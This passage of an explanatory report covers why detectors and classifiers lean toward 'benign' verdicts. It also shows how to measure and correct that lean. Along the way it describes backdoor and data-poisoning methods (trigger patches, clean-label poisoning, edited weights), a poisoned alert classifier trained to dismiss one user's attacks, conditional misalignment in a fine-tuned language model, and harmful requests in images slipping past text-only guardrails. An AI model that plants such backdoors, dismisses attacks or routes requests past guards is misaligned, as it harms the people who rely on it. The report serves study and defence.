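# Bias toward benign inputs in neural networks: how training data, poisoning and backdoors cause it, and how to find and remove it

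## What a bias toward benign inputs is

A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a picture or a log file, into an output, such as a label. It has a bias toward benign inputs when it does well on harmless or ordinary inputs but badly on malicious or manipulated ones. Its overall test score often still looks good. In one form of the bias, a security tool labels too many inputs "benign" and misses attacks. In the other, a model works correctly on inputs that resemble its ordinary training data but fails when a particular cue appears.

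A small experiment with security alerts shows an extreme bias toward "benign". Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, gave four language models an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", plus a summary of the network log around it. Half the runs used logs from a half-hour in which an attacker was probing a web server and guessing passwords, and half used logs from a quiet half-hour on the same server. Google's Gemma 3 27B returned "benign" in all 100 runs on the attack logs and all 100 on the quiet ones, so its correct answers on the quiet logs don't show that it could tell them from an attack. The other three models mostly answered "uncertain" on the attack logs, though Qwen3 30B returned "benign" in 35 runs. The runs repeat a single attack, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models miss attacks in general.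 The bias did depend on the information the model had. When the researchers had Gemma choose searches of the logs before giving its verdict, it flagged the attack in 81 runs and returned "benign" in 4.

A larger test produced less extreme numbers. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, investigate 225 attack-related and 1,022 benign alerts in five ways. The model dismissed 91 of the attack alerts (40.4%) with the best method and 70.2% with the worst. The best method's published scores imply only one false alarm among the benign alerts. Errors split 91 to 1 are a bias, because plain inaccuracy would spread them more evenly. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and neither Gemma 3 nor GPT-4.1 is a leading model any longer, so the exact rates may not apply to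 other attacks or newer models.

The standard example of a hidden cue involves road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added copies of stop-sign pictures to the training data, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each sign, and labelled these copies as speed-limit signs. The network classified 89.3% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without these copies. It labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

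Neither form has a settled name, so this report uses two working terms. *Benign-verdict bias* is a detector's tendency to label too many malicious inputs benign. *Clean-input bias* is good behaviour that holds only on inputs resembling the clean training data, meaning correctly labelled examples that nobody has tampered with.

The word "benign" has different meanings in malware research and backdoor research. In malware research it means harmless. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), which studies language models that classify programs as safe or dangerous, treats a benign sample as one the model should classify as safe. In backdoor research, a benign input is one without a trigger, the planted cue that activates the backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses this meaning when it describes backdoors as hidden behaviour that leaves performance on benign inputs intact. A malware analyst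 would therefore call a computer virus with no trigger malicious, while a backdoor researcher would call it a benign input.

A third part of the subject is conditional misalignment in language models, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead.

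### How a classifier learns and decides

A classifier is a network whose output is one of a fixed set of labels, or classes. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers collect inputs $x_i$ with known labels $z_i$, and an algorithm searches for the parameters $\Theta$ that make the total error on these examples as small as it can. In the notation of Gu and colleagues:

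$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$, $S$ is the number of examples, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the correct label.

Each example adds one term to this sum, so a class with many examples contributes many terms, and a network can reach a low total while doing poorly on a rare class. The sum also doesn't distinguish the feature the engineers had in mind from one that merely accompanies it. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the example of a dataset in which every picture of a snowmobile also contains snow. A network can reduce its loss on this dataset by relying on the snow, and may then fail on a snowmobile parked indoors.

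Engineers normally check the result on a validation set, a set of labelled examples left out of training. This check is limited when the validation examples come from the same source as the training data, because they share its gaps. For example, a set of ordinary road signs contains no yellow squares.

For each input, the network computes a probability for every class and usually returns the most probable class. A malware detector has only two classes, so its output can be reduced to one score, such as the probability that a file is malicious. A decision threshold turns this score into a verdict. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 passes a file that scores 0.4, while one with a threshold of 0.3 flags it. Benign-verdict bias can come from the scores or from a badly chosen threshold. The threshold is much easier to change, but lowering it will usually flag more harmless files too.

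A language model that answers in words has no visible threshold, and it may be able to give a third answer besides "malicious" and "benign". *TRIAGE-CPG* counts malware as correctly handled if the model either flags it or passes it on as suspicious, so the dangerous error is clearing it as benign. By that rule, GPT-5-mini, another model in the small alert experiment, missed no attacks, because it returned "uncertain" in all 100 attack runs. But it also returned "uncertain" in all 100 runs without an attack, so it saved no work.

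Few users train a large network from random starting parameters. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, adjusting all the parameters or only those in the last layers. This takes less computation than training from scratch, but the user inherits whatever the earlier training put into the model.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts such attacks by their aim. Some raise the error rate on inputs in general, and some make the model fail on a few inputs that the attacker chose beforehand. Others plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

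The trigger can be a patch, a word, a format, or an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses on a face. The target class is the label that the backdoored classifier gives to inputs containing the trigger. In the road-sign case, the trigger is the yellow square and the target class is "speed limit". For a face-recognition system, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) suggests a company's chief executive as the target class.

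Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger; Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, call it benign accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that end up in the target class. In the notation used above, the definition in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) becomes

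$$\text{attack success rate} = P\big(F_{\Theta}(x^{*}) = t \;\big|\; z \neq t\big)$$

where $x^{*}$ is a test input with the trigger inserted, $z$ is its true label and $t$ is the target class. The condition on the right leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway, because the classifier would be right to put them there. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, and a user who measures only clean accuracy learns nothing about the other.

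In the simplest poisoning, anyone who looks through the road-sign data can find stop signs labeled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning keeps every label correct, so checking pictures against labels doesn't reveal it. In one version, which Li and colleagues describe, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class. The attacker distorts them slightly to make their natural features less useful for learning, then adds the trigger, which the network learns instead.

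Attackers can also plant backdoors without poisoning the training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did so by directly editing the parameters of trained networks. Clean training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor if someone else has handled the model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), publishes a taxonomy and a glossary with official definitions of these and related terms.

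Li and colleagues credit *BadNets*, published in August 2017, with the first backdoor attack in deep learning, though attackers had tampered with the training data of spam filters and intrusion detectors well before then. The paper studied the risk to users who pay an outside firm to train a network or who download a finished one. It also showed that a backdoor could survive fine-tuning. After the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger.

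### Same symptom, different causes

A model can acquire either form of the bias by accident or because someone introduced it deliberately. This gives four combinations, and each needs a different remedy.

| | Biased verdict: too many malicious inputs labelled benign | Hidden condition: failure only when a cue appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental cause** | Harmless examples far outnumber malicious ones in the training data. Remedy: rebalance the data or move the threshold. | A cue happens to accompany one class in ordinary data. Remedy: add examples that break the link, then test with the cue present. |
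| **Deliberate cause** | An attacker labels malicious training examples as benign. Remedy: find the false labels, correct them and retrain. | An attacker plants a trigger. Remedy: find the trigger and remove the backdoor, or replace the model. |

A bias toward benign inputs commonly comes from imbalanced training data. Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced malware classification*, report that most apps in Android malware datasets are benign and that balancing the data improved malware detection. The malicious class is also imbalanced. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that some malware families appear in the data only once or twice, and that models recognise these rare families less often, although they are frequently new or high-risk.

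Hidden conditions can also arise without an attacker. A natural backdoor is a cue that works like a trigger although nobody planted it, and *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports examples in image and text models trained on clean data. Conditional misalignment can belong to either row of the table, since harmful examples may enter a language model's training data by mistake or because someone added them deliberately.

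A backdoor can also create a bias toward benign inputs. If an attacker chooses "benign" as the target class, the model labels malicious inputs benign whenever the hidden condition is met. For example, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained an alert classifier to dismiss every malicious alert from one named user.

Suppose a malware detector misses four malicious files in ten. That miss rate alone doesn't show where in the table the problem belongs. If harmless files far outnumbered malware in the training data, lowering the detection threshold or adding malware examples should help. If the missed files share a planted trigger, their scores may be so low that no threshold catches them without flagging too many harmless files, and training on more malware without the trigger is unlikely to remove the link between the trigger and the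 benign label. Conversely, someone who searches for a trigger in a model whose only problem is imbalanced training data may find a natural trigger, one that nobody planted, and wrongly conclude that there was an attack.

The cause may also lie outside the training data. In the GPT-4.1 study, Tsegai and colleagues found that an empty search result often led the model to dismiss an alert. One of the five approaches, which searched step by step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The researchers then built a procedure that requires stronger evidence for dismissal and uses separate copies of the model to challenge and judge each proposed verdict. With the same GPT-4.1 and no retraining, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, while the share of all alerts sent to human analysts rose to 18.4%.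 A fault of this kind is worth ruling out before changing the training data.

### Other meanings of "bias"

"Bias" has several established meanings in machine learning, and Hellström and colleagues found that the definitions sometimes overlap or contradict each other. Three of these meanings are easy to confuse with a bias toward benign inputs.

Inside a network, a bias is a constant that each neuron adds to its weighted inputs. A neuron with inputs $a$, weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\phi(w \cdot a + b)$, where $\phi$ is a simple function. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace this use of the word to ADALINE, an early neural network of 1960. Ordinary networks contain many such constants, and their presence does not indicate a fault. However, the constant in the last layer of a two-class detector can affect its bias toward benign inputs, because changing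 the constant has the same effect as moving the threshold. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, use "neuron bias" in a different sense, to mean a supposed tendency of neurons to favour the features of certain classes, with which they try to explain some behaviour of poisoned networks.

In public debate, a biased model is usually one that treats social groups unfairly, such as a face-recognition system that works worse for people of colour because most of its training pictures showed white people. Having too few training examples of one kind can cause both this unfairness and benign-verdict bias. But a detector can miss half of all malware without treating any group of people worse than another.

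Statisticians use "bias" in a different sense, as a contrast to variance. A model with high bias is too simple to capture the pattern in its data, while one with high variance fits the noise. A backdoored network need not have high bias in this sense, because it has fitted both the ordinary pattern and what the attacker added to it.

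## Measuring how far a model leans toward benign

Measuring a detector's bias toward benign (harmless) verdicts requires counting its misses and false alarms separately. The evaluator chooses test inputs that match those the detector will receive in use, then reports recall, the share of malicious inputs the detector flags, and the false positive rate, the share of benign inputs it wrongly flags. The evaluator compares both rates with those of a model that always answers "benign", then varies the detector's threshold and counts again.

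### Choosing the test inputs

Error rates measured on a test set apply only to similar inputs. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 90% used data that at least partly failed to represent the real problem.

They also measured how this can affect results, using DREBIN, a method for detecting Android malware. When tested on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, it detected 96.4% of the malicious apps. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to "benign", so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. A company that tested only on the first mixture would expect to miss about 4 in 100 malicious apps,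 but even a classifier trained on Google Play malware missed about 15 in 100.

The test files should also be newer than the training files, as the TESSERACT malware study argued, because a detector in use always scans files from after its training. Illes (2022), in *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance*, found that a test of Windows malware detectors needed at least eight harmless files for each malicious one to predict performance in use reliably. One likely reason is that a false positive rate of 1% or less is hard to estimate from a few hundred harmless files.

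### Error rates and the always-benign comparison

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, mixes the two error rates in proportions set by the base rate. If $\pi$ is the share of malicious inputs, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi R + (1-\pi)(1-F)$$

A model that always answers "benign" has $R = 0$ and $F = 0$, so its accuracy is $1-\pi$. If 10% of inputs are malicious, it is 90% accurate but catches none of them. Illes puts the real share of malware among Windows files at about 3%, which would give this model 97% accuracy. Yet in a survey Illes cites, 36 of 40 malware-detection papers reported only accuracy.

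The same formula explains why accuracy on DREBIN fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% when recall fell by 12 points: only one app in eleven was malicious. Always answering "benign" would have given 90.9% accuracy on either dataset.

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious. *TRACE* (2026) points out that a guardrail (a filter that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model) can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. In the larger alert study described earlier, GPT-4.1 with its best method had a precision of 99% but missed four in ten attacks.

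Balanced accuracy, the average of $R$ and $1-F$, is better because it gives the always-benign model 50% whatever the base rate. But it doesn't show the direction of the errors. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of two language models deciding when to call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A test report therefore needs both rates, preferably with the raw counts.

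### Varying the threshold

Recall and the false positive rate describe a detector at one threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Two detectors with similar recall at one false positive rate can have very different recall at another.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found a large difference of this kind in *Reasoning's Razor*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label text as safe or unsafe, and ran it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. With reasoning and the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe texts and 15.3% of safe ones, averaged over nine test sets. When they tightened the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of safe texts, it flagged 13.8% of unsafe ones. Without reasoning, the model was less accurate overall but flagged 40.0% of unsafe texts at the 1% setting. Reasoning had pushed most scores below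 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong, so a strict threshold couldn't separate confident mistakes from confident correct answers. An operator who needed few false alarms but chose the version with higher overall accuracy would have missed far more unsafe texts.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to pick the final threshold for a guardrail. One takes the threshold with the largest value of $R - F$, called the Youden index. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score that any known harmful input received, which catches all of the known harmful inputs but causes more false alarms. With either rule, the operator should pick the threshold on data separate from the test data. Arp and colleagues list tuning thresholds on the test set among the common causes of over-optimistic results.

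### Separating a lean from a weak ability to discriminate

A detector with a recall of 60% may have scores that separate the classes well but a threshold that is too high, or its scores may barely separate the classes at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, has a separate measure for each problem.

The theory treats the scores of harmless and malicious inputs as two bell curves with the same spread. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity $d'$. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. Put that midpoint at zero, and the two rates are

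$$R = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = z(R) - z(F), \qquad c = -0.5\,[z(R) + z(F)]$$

When $d'$ is zero, the detector flags malicious and harmless inputs at the same rate. The detector leans toward "benign" when $c$ is positive and toward "malicious" when $c$ is negative.

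Take a detector with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.02. Since $z(0.60)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.02)$ about −2.05, $d'$ is about 2.31 and $c$ about 0.90. The scores separate the classes fairly well, but the threshold sits almost a full standard deviation on the benign side of neutral. If the bell curves are a good description, moving the threshold would have these effects:

| False positive rate | Recall | $c$ | $d'$ |
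|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 1.17 | 2.31 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.90 | 2.31 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 12% | 88% | 0 | 2.31 |

Another detector with the same recall of 0.60 but a false positive rate of 0.40 has a $c$ of zero and a $d'$ of only 0.51. It misses just as many attacks but doesn't lean toward either class. It needs better data or better features, because lowering its threshold would cause too many false alarms.

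A positive $c$ is sometimes the best choice. If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm and 10% of inputs are malicious, the threshold with the fewest total errors is at $c = \ln(9)/d'$, or about 0.95 for this detector. So a team that tunes the detector for accuracy will arrive at nearly the same lean. If a miss is instead nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the best $c$ is zero. Judging whether a lean is too strong therefore requires stating how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm.

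The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of flagged inputs in each class and 1 to the class size. Gemma 3, which flagged 0 of 100 attack runs and 0 of 100 quiet runs in the small alert experiment, then gets a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of 2.58, the highest value possible with 100 runs of each kind. GPT-4.1's main problem was a bias against flagging attacks, with a $d'$ of roughly 3.3 and a $c$ of roughly 1.4 without any correction, though these figures are imprecise because they depend on a single false alarm.

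For language models, changing the instructions can have the same effect as moving a threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. They counted a refusal as a flag. The average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Making the prompts more explicit and adding a rule for doubtful cases lowered $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed near 2.4. An operator can evidently make a model flag more by rewriting its prompt, but shouldn't expect it to get better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The values of $c$ are probably somewhat too high, because the study counted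 a clarifying question or a safe alternative as a failure to flag. The three leading commercial models in the study also responded to only 28 to 30 different requests each.

Some other cautions apply to $d'$ and $c$:

- Values of $c$ from different test sets aren't comparable, because each set has its own mix of easy and hard examples, as Dong and colleagues explain.
- A language model may simply prefer one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions, so that "No" meant "act", and found that a liking for "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance in 4 of 16 models. The other 12 stayed reluctant.
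- The setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, its temperature, should stay fixed. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that it affected both sensitivity and criterion.

The two bell curves may also have different spreads, in which case $d'$ changes with the threshold. The averages that Chegini and colleagues report for the reasoning classifier give a $d'$ of about 1.76 at the default threshold. If $d'$ were the same at every threshold, recall at a 1% false positive rate would be about 29%, about twice the 13.8% they measured. Measuring recall at the threshold the operator will use is safer than calculating it from another threshold.

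### How rare attacks push operators toward benign

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate classifies 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are malicious. It catches 90 of the 100 malicious inputs but also flags 495 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only about 15% of the inputs it flags are malicious. Its accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 99% of a model that labels every input benign.

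People often overlook this effect, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm under such conditions, but didn't test this.

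A malware detector can meet the field's strict standards and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. *Echelon* (Durai Raju and Wang, 2021) cites a requirement of at least 90% recall with a false positive rate of 1% or lower. On 10,000 inputs, 100 of them malicious, a detector that just met this requirement would raise 99 false alarms and 90 correct ones.

Raising the threshold is the obvious way to shorten the queue. If the operators of the first detector raise it until the false positive rate is 0.5%, the bell-curve model predicts about 50 false alarms and 64 real ones. The queue shrinks from 585 alarms to about 114, more than half of them real, and accuracy rises to just over 99%. But $c$ also rises from 0.18 to 1.11, and the number of missed attacks rises from 10 to 36. Missed attacks don't appear in the queue, so the operators would discover this change only by sending known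 malicious inputs through the detector again.

### When every input gets the same answer

A model may have zero recall because it never receives the harmful content, not because of its threshold or training data. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, August 2026) tested two text-only guardrails, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B. Given 100 harmful requests as text, WildGuard blocked all of them and Llama Guard blocked 81. The researchers then put the same words in images, without disguising them, and sent a fixed sentence as text asking the model to answer the question in the image. Neither guard blocked any of the 100.

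The researchers also sent pictures of 100 ordinary harmless requests and 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the guards passed all of them. The result on harmful requests alone looks like an extreme lean toward benign, but each guard gave the same answer to all 300 inputs, so the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of benign requests blocked was zero. When the requests were sent as text, that difference was 87 points for WildGuard and 80 for Llama Guard measured against the ordinary requests, and 22 and 71 points measured against the dangerous-sounding ones.

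The interface was the cause, because neither guard accepts images and the testing software dropped the picture before calling them, so they never received the request. Lowering the threshold or adding malicious text to the training data couldn't have fixed that. A third guard, which reads images, blocked 99 of the 100 harmful requests in either form.

Testing the whole system could easily have hidden the text-only guards' failure to stop harmful pictures. With one of these guards in front of it, InternVL3 8B refused 91 of the 100 harmful pictures, but every refusal came from the model, not the guard. The failure was clearer with Pixtral 12B, which is more willing to answer. Harmful pictures succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

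A model that always gives the same answer is easiest to spot in the raw counts. If it flags 0 of 100 harmful inputs and 0 of 200 benign ones, the log-linear correction gives a $d'$ of about 0.23. Because the groups differ in size, this value falsely suggests that the model can slightly distinguish harmful inputs from benign ones.

### Testing a suspected cue with matched pairs

A matched-pair test can show whether a particular feature causes a model to miss malicious inputs, which average error rates can't. The tester runs each malicious input through the model twice, once unchanged and once with the suspected feature added, and keeps everything else the same. Any consistent difference in the verdicts comes from the feature or from the act of adding it.

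The comparison uses only the pairs whose two verdicts differ. Suppose that, among 100 malicious files, the cue changes 15 verdicts from "malicious" to "benign" and 3 from "benign" to "malicious". If the cue had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Zhang and colleagues used for their paired comparisons.

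The unchanged copies also matter when testing for backdoors. If "benign" is the target class and a detector already misses 40% of malware, even a trigger that has no effect will have an "attack success rate" of 40%. The paired difference between altered and unchanged copies removes this background. Adding an irrelevant cue of similar size to another copy helps check whether the model is disturbed by any alteration at all. Zhang and colleagues ran this check by attaching an unrelated picture to requests for unguarded models, and the attacks' success rate changed by only −4 to +6 points.

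A model's scores can show biases that its verdicts don't. Dong and colleagues built pairs in which the tool stays the same and the situation changes, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. If a model answers "yes" to both, the room's humidity may have no effect on its output, or it may have an effect that is too small to overcome a bias toward "yes". If humidity has no effect, the model scores "yes" above "no" by the same margin in both cases. Similarly, a cue that lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but would at 0.7.

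The test also works for language models that write free text. Replacing a road trip with a fishing trip, as in the study of conditional misalignment, follows the same idea.

Results with and without a cue, such as a backdoor trigger, belong in separate columns. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) used one set of images to measure accuracy and another in which every image carried the trigger. Several combinations of network and trigger had attack success rates above 60%, yet the choice of trigger made very little difference to accuracy.

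### What a test without failures can prove

Sometimes a detector makes no mistakes in a test. That doesn't make its failure rate zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If each input fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

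The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *R-BED* (2026) uses the exact formula to calculate that 29, 299 and 2,995 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. The approximation is slightly too high for small tests. For 0 failures in 20, the rule gives 15%, while the exact calculation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives 13.9%. The idea is well established in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without a death.

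For missed attacks, $n$ counts only the malicious inputs in the test. If a test of 10,000 files includes 100 malicious ones and the model misses none, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. Likewise, if a threshold is set at the lowest score among 100 known harmful inputs, up to about 3% of similar inputs could score lower and get through. Repeated runs on a single attack, as in the small alert experiment, don't count as separate inputs.

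The rule also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the model will meet, and an attacker with a trigger can break that assumption at will. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels 3,000 ordinary stop signs correctly. Its failure rate on ordinary stop signs is then probably below 0.1%. If $q$ is the share of signs that carry the trigger, $A$ the failure rate on those signs and $e$ the failure rate on the rest, the overall failure rate is

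$$qA + (1-q)e$$

In the test $q$ was zero, so the result puts an upper limit on $e$, but $A$ could still be as high as 100%. Testing thirty thousand more ordinary signs would lower the limit on $e$ but still leave $A$ unknown. In use, the attacker decides how often the trigger appears.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges the value of a passed test more generally, by how much more often an unsafe model would fail it than a safe one. Suppose a search procedure would expose 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. One search that finds nothing is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 passed prompts, if an unsafe model would fail such prompts once in 1,000 tries and a safe one once in 2,000. On inputs without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model fails about as often as a clean one, so passing them is almost no evidence that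 the backdoor is absent.

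## How ordinary training data creates the bias and how to correct it

Class proportions, accidental cues and natural backdoors in ordinary training data can all bias a detector toward "benign". Correcting for class proportions can be as simple as multiplying by one number, but correcting for cues and natural backdoors usually requires different data or more training.

### How class proportions enter the score

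Bayes' rule shows how the share of malicious training examples affects a detector's score. For an input $x$ and a training set in which a share $\pi$ of the examples is malicious,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid \text{malicious})}{p(x\mid \text{benign})} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the log odds that the input is malicious. The first term on the right, the log likelihood ratio, compares how common inputs like $x$ are among malicious and benign examples. The second term, the log prior odds, depends only on the class proportions, so it is the same for every input.

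Ordinary training teaches a network to estimate how likely an input is to be malicious, given its features, so its scores include the prior odds of its training data. If 1% of the examples are malicious, those odds are 1 to 99, and an input's features must be 99 times as common in malware as in harmless files for the score to reach 0.5. If 10% are malicious, 9 times is enough. The stricter requirement is right for a team that wants the fewest total errors and expects 1% of the files it scans in use to be malware. If malware is more common in use than it was in training, the same requirement makes the network miss malware unnecessarily.

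The correction replaces the old prior odds with the new ones. For a model trained at 1% malicious and used at 10%, the prior odds rise from 1/99 to 1/9, so the odds of every score need multiplying by 11. A file with a score of 0.20 then gets

$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times\frac{1/9}{1/99} = 0.25\times 11 = 2.75, \qquad \frac{2.75}{1+2.75}\approx 0.73$$

At a threshold of 0.5, its classification changes from "benign" to "malicious" without retraining. The same correction can also lower scores. If a team trains a model on equal numbers of both classes and then uses it where 10% of inputs are malicious, the team has to divide the odds by 9, which lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.31. Balanced training data therefore produces scores that are too high for most real settings.

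Moving the threshold gives the same verdicts as correcting the scores. A corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of 1/12, or about 0.083, so the operator can keep the original scores and flag everything above 0.083. The threshold can also account for how harmful each kind of error is. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold on the original scores drops to 0.01.

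### What the correction assumes

The original scores must be calibrated, so that, for example, about a fifth of training-like inputs with a score of 0.20 are malicious. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) makes this an explicit condition of the method. The reasoning classifier described earlier would probably not meet it, because it makes confident mistakes. Multiplying the odds by 11 raises a score of 0.001 only to 0.011, so an attack that the classifier confidently scored as benign would still be missed.

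The network may also have learned a prior that differs from the class shares in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the learned prior by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over many inputs, then corrects for that prior instead of the class shares. This improved the accuracy of existing image classifiers in all twelve comparisons on two data sets with many rare classes, but only by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

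The operator also needs to know the base rate where the detector is used, and estimates of it can differ widely. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of the share of malware among Android apps, from about 6% in one company's records to 16.3% in a large research collection. For the model trained at 1%, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.41 if the true base rate is 6% and 0.68 if it is 16.3%, so the choice of estimate can determine whether the app is flagged. The same study reports that malicious files can even be the majority of the files people download as software. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) proposes a method that adjusts to an unknown or changing base rate while the detector is running.

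Finally, the correction assumes that malware encountered in deployment looks like the malware in the training data and that only its share has changed. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this is doubtful for rare classes, because a few examples don't cover the variety found in deployment. If the network has estimated the likelihood ratio badly, adjusting the prior term won't fix it.

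### Comparing the methods

Engineers have several other ways to change the balance between the classes, and some of them require retraining.

| Method | What it changes | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | The verdicts | Needs no retraining and is easy to undo | Can't improve the order in which the scores rank the inputs |
| Logit adjustment after training | The scores | Also works with many classes | Needs calibrated scores |
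| Logit adjustment during training | The loss | Builds the correction into the network | Needs retraining |
| Resampling | The training examples | Can change the shape of the boundary between the classes | Discards benign examples or repeats malicious ones |
| Reweighting the loss | The influence of each example | Keeps all the data | Can lose its effect in large networks |

A logit is a network's raw output for a class, before it is converted to a probability. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's training share from that class's logit, which raises rare classes relative to common ones. With two classes, this is equivalent to moving the threshold (*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning*). It is more useful for a model that sorts malware into many families, because such a model has no single threshold to move. The version used during training adds the logarithms to the logits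 when computing the loss and omits them when the trained network is used, so the network has to learn larger logits for rare classes.

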